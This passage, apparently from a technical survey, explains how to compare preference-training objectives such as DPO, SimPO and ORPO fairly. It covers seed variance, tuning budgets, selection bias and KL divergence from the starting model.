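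Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between one run of A and one run of B then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, however many prompts the judge reads. Even if the objectives are equally good, one run will lead the other by more than 2.8 points about a third of the time. Head-to-head tests have the same problem because, near 50%, a change in a model's strength moves its win rate against the other trained model about as much as its win rate against a reference.

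With m runs of each objective, the 2.8 points shrink to 2.8/√m. If judging were perfect, detecting a true gap of 5 points would take two runs of each objective, a gap of 2 points would take 13, and a gap of 1 point would take 50, by the looser standard used earlier for judgements (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power).

A researcher with m runs of each objective can score all 2m models against a reference, pair each run of A with one run of B (m matched pairs), or test every run of A against every run of B (m² crossed pairs). If each comparison uses n prompts and a single verdict has variance v, the variance of the estimated gap is

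$$\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{2v}{mn}}_{\text{reference}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{v}{mn}}_{\text{matched}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{v}{m^2n}}_{\text{crossed}}$$

The first term, which comes from the runs, is the same in all three. For σ = 2 points, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and win rates near 50%, the standard deviations in points are:

| Design | Judgements | From runs | From judging | Total |
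|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, against a reference | 1,610 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| One run each, head to head | 805 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Five runs each, against a reference | 8,050 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Five matched pairs | 4,025 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 25 crossed pairs | 20,125 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Crossing the runs takes five times as many judgements as matching them and removes only 0.2 points of error. The real reduction is even smaller, because the formulas treat all verdicts as independent, while crossed pairs reuse the same responses. Ten matched pairs would bring the total error down to 1.1 points with 8,050 judgements, but would require ten more training runs. Each run appears in five of the 25 crossed win rates, so a standard error that treats those win rates as independent would be about half the true one.

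Two runs that share a seed process the data in the same order, so some of the random variation in their scores may cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which uses DPO to train a model to describe its own internal activations in words, computes DPO's gain over the starting model separately for each of five seeds. The gain was much larger than its variation between seeds, which is good evidence that DPO helped in that setting.

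Three seeds are often too few to establish a difference. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compares two ways of choosing prompts for DPO training, using matched seeds. The differences in score were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All three are positive, but a 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about −0.02 to 0.07, which includes zero.

### How much runs vary

Published estimates of the variation between training runs differ widely. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the proposed objective beat DPO by about 4 points. The standard deviations across three runs of each method were 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the gap is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

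Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found more variation, after first finding almost none. Li, the sole author of this preprint, built software called OXRL that trains models with 51 different algorithms on shared data and evaluation code. Early runs of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. The software had never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so all three runs were the same run. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods. SFT here means supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, and the scores are percentages of maths problems solved:

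| Method | Before the fix | Three seeds after the fix | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

The original SimPO score was almost 5 points above the new mean, although its apparent standard deviation was zero. KTO and SimPO also varied far more than IPO, so an estimate of σ for one objective may not apply to another.

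These runs give only weak support for matching seeds. The gap between KTO and DPO varied less when runs were paired by seed than it would have if the runs were unrelated (a standard deviation of 1.6 points instead of 2.3), but the gap between SimPO and DPO varied more (2.9 instead of 2.3). Three seeds are too few to tell whether runs that share a seed but use different losses have much random variation in common.

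Some papers report variation across seeds after training only one model per setting. The five seeds in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) control how a trained model samples its answers, so the confidence intervals cover sampling noise but not variation between training runs.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li's largest experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of 20 objectives, including DPO, using five seeds per objective, which accounts for 100 of the study's roughly 240 training runs. The study's models came from the Qwen 2.5 family, and the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at school-level maths problems in the GSM8K dataset. The main score is accuracy on 1,319 GSM8K test questions. A program checks each answer, so the score requires no judge or opponent, but it measures correctness on one kind of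 task, not which responses people prefer.

DPO averaged 49.8% and ranked twelfth. ORPO, which adds a supervised term and uses no training reference, came first with 53.9%, and SimPO came last with 38.2%. Li tested each of the other 19 objectives against DPO. At the usual 5% level, 19 tests would produce about one false positive on average even if no objective truly differed from DPO, so Li divided the level by 19 and required p < 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO did not meet this threshold (p = 0.013). The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a milder correction, gives the same result on Li's p-values.

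Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains, but the data are not enough to show that. Taken alone, ORPO's result has a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 points. Li claims 80% power to detect effects of 1 point, yet DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. With five runs each and that much variation, an uncorrected test reaches 80% power only when the true difference is about 4.6 points, and the corrected test only when it is nearly 8. Most of the variants could be 3 points better than DPO and still not reach statistical significance.

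A claim of no difference needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than the smallest effect of interest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also requires declaring that effect in advance and using enough seeds to detect it.

The spread between Li's seeds is hard to interpret. For 12 of the 20 objectives, the final training loss was identical under all five seeds, a sign of the same shuffling fault, yet the reported accuracies vary between seeds for every objective. Li also estimates the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. That is consistent with the 1.2-point gap between DPO, IPO and KTO before the fix, but the gap after the fix was 3.2 points.

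### A ranking that changes with model size

Li's most striking result is that SimPO was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Strict scoring counts an answer only if it is in the required format, while flexible scoring also accepts answers in other formats. The starting model is the Qwen model before any of this training:

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
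|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.2% | 10.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 54.4% | 18.4% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | – | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 15.3% | – | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 14.4% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Each score at 7 billion parameters is effectively from a single run, because the shuffling fault produced the standard deviations of 0.0 that Li reports at that size. SimPO's three corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters spanned more than 4 points, so its 2-point lead over DPO at 7 billion is weak evidence of a real difference. SimPO's move from 16 points behind SFT to 9 points ahead is too large to attribute to chance, but most of that 9-point lead comes from formatting, as Li acknowledges. With flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth and leads SFT by less than a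 point.

The results at 3 billion parameters show why a starting-model baseline is useful. A comparison of the trained models alone would put SimPO 7.5 points behind DPO. Comparing both with the starting model in the first row shows that SimPO training made the model worse, while DPO improved it. Under flexible scoring, however, the starting model solves 62.9% of the problems, and every trained model with a flexible score is 19 to 22 points lower. SFT and DPO made the model better at presenting answers in the required format but worse at getting them right.

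The estimate of variation at this size is also uncertain because it comes from only two DPO runs, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li suggests that training becomes less stable at 3 billion parameters and reports a standard deviation of 2.01 points for DPO. The usual formula for a sample gives 2.84 points.

On other tasks the methods barely differed. The 1.5-billion-parameter models' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. Li describes the MATH ranking as an inversion, with SimPO rising from last to second. An accuracy of 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of 0.6 points, so that ranking is indistinguishable from chance.

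SimPO may have done poorly partly because of its settings. Its margin is met when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the required difference was 5, which means the preferred response's tokens had to be about 150 times (e⁵) as probable as the rejected response's, on a geometric average. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO on maths problems for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the best β was 20 and the best γ/β was 0.8, which requires the preferred response's tokens to be only about twice as probable.

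### Tuning every objective

Using the same β for every objective makes a comparison unfair, because β multiplies a different quantity in each loss. On one model and dataset, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β was 0.003 for DPO, 1.0 for SimPO and 0.0003 for NCA, an objective that scores each response separately. Li, however, used β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran eight objectives through the same pipeline, with supervised fine-tuning first and then preference training from the resulting checkpoint on a fixed set of pairs. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, were designed to do both steps at once and had no β. For these two, the researchers moved the supervised term into the first step and added a β. For each of the eight objectives, they searched over at least six values of β and, in most cases, four learning rates. They used about 651 GPU-days in total.

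Some published differences between objectives disappeared. In the experiment that trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama on one dataset for both steps, ORPO in its original form scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. With a separate supervised step, ORPO scored 24.1%. Tuning β mattered as much. In the larger experiment on the same model, it raised ORPO's score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3, and on a summarisation task it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. A paper that used untuned ASFT as its baseline could therefore have reported a large improvement from almost any new loss.

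The next table gives the results of that larger experiment. The number of settings counts the combinations of β and learning rate that the paper lists. The two AlpacaEval 2 columns are length-controlled.

| Objective | Type | Settings | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of top three | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 28.25% | 25.67% | 20.9% |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 28.18% | 27.07% | 19.1% |
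| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 27.65% | 26.99% | 21.5% |
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 26.82% | 26.16% | 19.0% |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 23.21% | 22.51% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 23.19% | 22.75% | 15.2% |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 23.15% | 22.52% | 17.3% |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 20.82% | 20.26% | 13.5% |

The four pairwise objectives score within 1.4 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. On average, they score 5.1 points higher than the pointwise objectives. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared this grouping with all 70 ways of dividing the eight objectives into two groups of four, and no other division gave a larger gap (p = 1/70, or 0.014). The same grouping also gave the largest gap on Mistral 7B and on maths problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

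### Pairwise and pointwise losses

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, r_w for the preferred response and r_l for the rejected one. Adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged. A pointwise loss pushes r_w up and r_l down separately, so it also depends on the level of the scores. For ASFT, in its simplest form, the loss is −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), and its response to raising both scores together is

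$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_w}+\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_l}=\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)-1$$

The derivatives of a pairwise loss with respect to r_w and r_l always sum to zero. If r_w = 3 and r_l = 1, the pair is already in the right order, but the derivatives of the ASFT loss sum to 0.68, so lowering both scores by the same small amount would still reduce the loss.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a pointwise loss wastes capacity when some prompts have high scores for all their responses, because part of training goes to removing that shared level instead of ordering the responses. They tested this with tiny neural networks on artificial data, averaging over 1,000 seeds. All the objectives ordered the pairs equally well when the data had no shared levels. Adding shared levels gave pairwise losses an advantage in networks of intermediate size, but the difference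 disappeared above four hidden units. The researchers compare these larger networks to language models on easy tasks, and the smallest networks to small language models on hard ones.

The evidence from language models is harder to interpret, because most of the instruction-following and summarisation results are scores against a fixed reference. On summarisation, the easy task, GPT-4o compared each model's output with reference summaries from the dataset. Models trained with seven of the eight objectives scored between 90.5% and 92.9%, counting ties as half a win. Under Bradley-Terry, a model scoring 92.9% would win 58% of direct comparisons with one scoring 90.5%. With 500 prompts and scores this close to 100%, we can't tell whether the difference is real or noise.

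Something similar happened with the three-billion-parameter model, the hard case. On Arena-Hard the pairwise lead was only 1.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the larger model. But the smaller models scored around 5% or 6%, and at that level a 1.4-point lead implies a direct win rate of about 56%, close to the 58% implied by the larger model's lead. Two other benchmarks do support a smaller difference at this size. The length-controlled AlpacaEval scores imply a win rate of about 51%, and on MT-Bench, where a judge grades each answer on its own, the average pairwise lead was 0.01 points, compared with 0.25 for the larger model. Direct tests between one pairwise and one pointwise model at each size would be a better check of the theory.

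### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test prompts

Each score in the best-setting column is the highest of several scores on AlpacaEval 2 itself. It is therefore biased upwards, because a setting can score highest partly by luck. If all of an objective's settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 0.8 points, the best of seven scores would overstate the true score by about 1.1 points on average, and the best of 36 by about 1.7.

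ORPO's results show that ranking objectives by their best setting can be unreliable. ORPO ranks first among the pairwise objectives by its best setting but last by the mean of its top three. That drop may mean that ORPO is sensitive to its settings, that its best run was lucky, or both. Each setting was trained only once, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The finding that pairwise losses do better than pointwise ones still holds. The pointwise objectives had at least as many settings as any pairwise objective, so the bias should have favoured them, but they still scored lower. The order of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO is less certain. SimPO had only seven settings because the researchers tried a single learning rate, and it came first on Arena-Hard, which they did not use to choose settings.

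The remedy is to choose each objective's settings on validation prompts and run the final test once on new prompts. A fixed reference works well for the first step because a researcher can score dozens of checkpoints on one scale without comparing every pair. The researcher can then compare the chosen DPO and SimPO checkpoints head-to-head on the new prompts.

### What counts as an equal budget

Published comparisons often change several things at once. *RainbowPO* names differences in the base model, the training data, the experimental setup and the evaluation metric as reasons why results from separate papers are hard to compare. It trains several objectives on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model and the same pairs. Even then, the answer depends on how long training lasts and how carefully each objective is tuned. The table gives SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, in points,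 against the same GPT-4 Turbo responses:

| Judge and score | One epoch | Three epochs, further tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, raw | 0.2 | −1.7 |

DPO gained much more than SimPO from the longer training and extra tuning, so a comparison that ended after one epoch (one pass through the training data) would show a far larger advantage for SimPO. Training length and tuning changed together, so the table can't separate their effects.

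*RainbowPO* also tests the individual components of the objectives. SimPO divides by length, adds a margin and drops DPO's training reference, so a win for SimPO over DPO does not show which difference helped. Adding only the division by length to DPO raised its length-controlled score from 41.9% to 44.3%, while adding only a margin slightly lowered it. The effect of a change can also depend on which others are present. Blending DPO's training reference with SimPO's margin lowered the score by 1.7 points when added to plain DPO, but raised it by 3.2 points when added to DPO with division by length.

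The paper's own proposal combines three changes and reaches 51.7%, compared with 48.4% for SimPO. The paper searched for the best settings as it added each change, and used AlpacaEval 2 results to choose some of them. It also adjusted the learning-rate warm-up, which is not part of the loss, and this coincided with a 1.1-point gain. The 3.3-point lead is therefore a result of the whole training recipe, including the tuning and the warm-up.

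No single definition of an equal tuning budget suits every purpose. Giving each objective the same number of runs disadvantages those with more parameters to tune, while trying the same number of values for each parameter gives those objectives more runs and so more chances of a high score by luck. If computing time is equal, an objective that takes longer per run gets less tuning. Comparing results after a small, fixed budget shows which objective is easiest to use, but finding the best attainable model requires tuning each objective until it stops improving. The two comparisons can favor different objectives, and reporting the best validation score after 5, 10 and 20 runs would address both.

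### Comparing models at equal distance from the starting model

Two tuned checkpoints can still differ in how far training has moved them. Researchers usually measure this as the KL divergence from the starting model. They can estimate it without a judge by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging log π_θ(y|x) − log π_start(y|x).

Best-of-N sampling shows how much the distance matters. With a selector that shares the judge's preferences, it has the N/(N + 1) win rate over the starting model given earlier, and its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The best of two has a win rate of 67% at a divergence of 0.19, while the best of 16 has a win rate of 94% at 1.84. Comparing method A at N = 16 with method B at N = 2 would therefore show a 27-point gap even if A and B were identical.

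In preference training, quality often rises with distance at first and then falls, as the model starts to exploit flaws in the preference data or the reward. Researchers call this over-optimisation and knew it from RLHF before DPO existed. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues published scaling laws for it in DPO-style training in 2024. Because of it, one checkpoint per objective can put the objectives in the wrong order. Take these invented win rates over a reference:

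| KL divergence from the starting model | Objective A | Objective B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 56% |
| 20 | 60% | 62% |
| 40 | 63% | 65% |
| 80 | 58% | 60% |

B is better at every distance. But if a researcher trains one model with each objective, and training happens to stop at a distance of 40 for A and 80 for B, A leads by 63% to 60%. Comparing A at 40 with B at 10 would widen A's lead to 7 points. Head-to-head tests of these checkpoints would probably favour A too, because the problem is the choice of checkpoints.

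Gorbatovski and colleagues drew such curves by training each objective with different values of β, keeping the best learning rate for each value, and plotting the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score against KL divergence. They kept the Pareto front, the models for which no other model trained with the same objective had both a higher score and a smaller divergence. On the eight-billion-parameter model, the pairwise objectives reached higher scores than the pointwise ones, although the confidence intervals overlapped. On summarisation and on the smaller model, the curves did not clearly separate. Testing several values of β makes it less likely that the pairwise lead came only from an unlucky choice of β for the pointwise objectives, but it does not remove the selection bias, because the best learning rate at each point was again chosen by benchmark score.

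The curves can only be compared where they overlap. A large β keeps a DPO model close to the starting model, but the losses of ORPO and ASFT contain no training reference, and their curves do not begin near a divergence of zero. Models with equal divergence can also differ in other ways. Divergence adds up over a response's tokens, so a model that writes longer answers can have a larger total even if it has changed no more per token. Reporting both the total and the average per token shows this.

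If two curves cross, neither objective is better in general. One may improve the model more for a small move away from the starting model, which suits a developer who wants to preserve the model's other abilities, while the other has the higher peak. Scoring six checkpoints of each objective against a reference takes 12 sets of judgements and puts both curves on one scale. Direct tests can then be reserved for the most important comparisons, which are between the two peaks, chosen on validation prompts, and within one or two pairs of checkpoints with nearly equal divergence.
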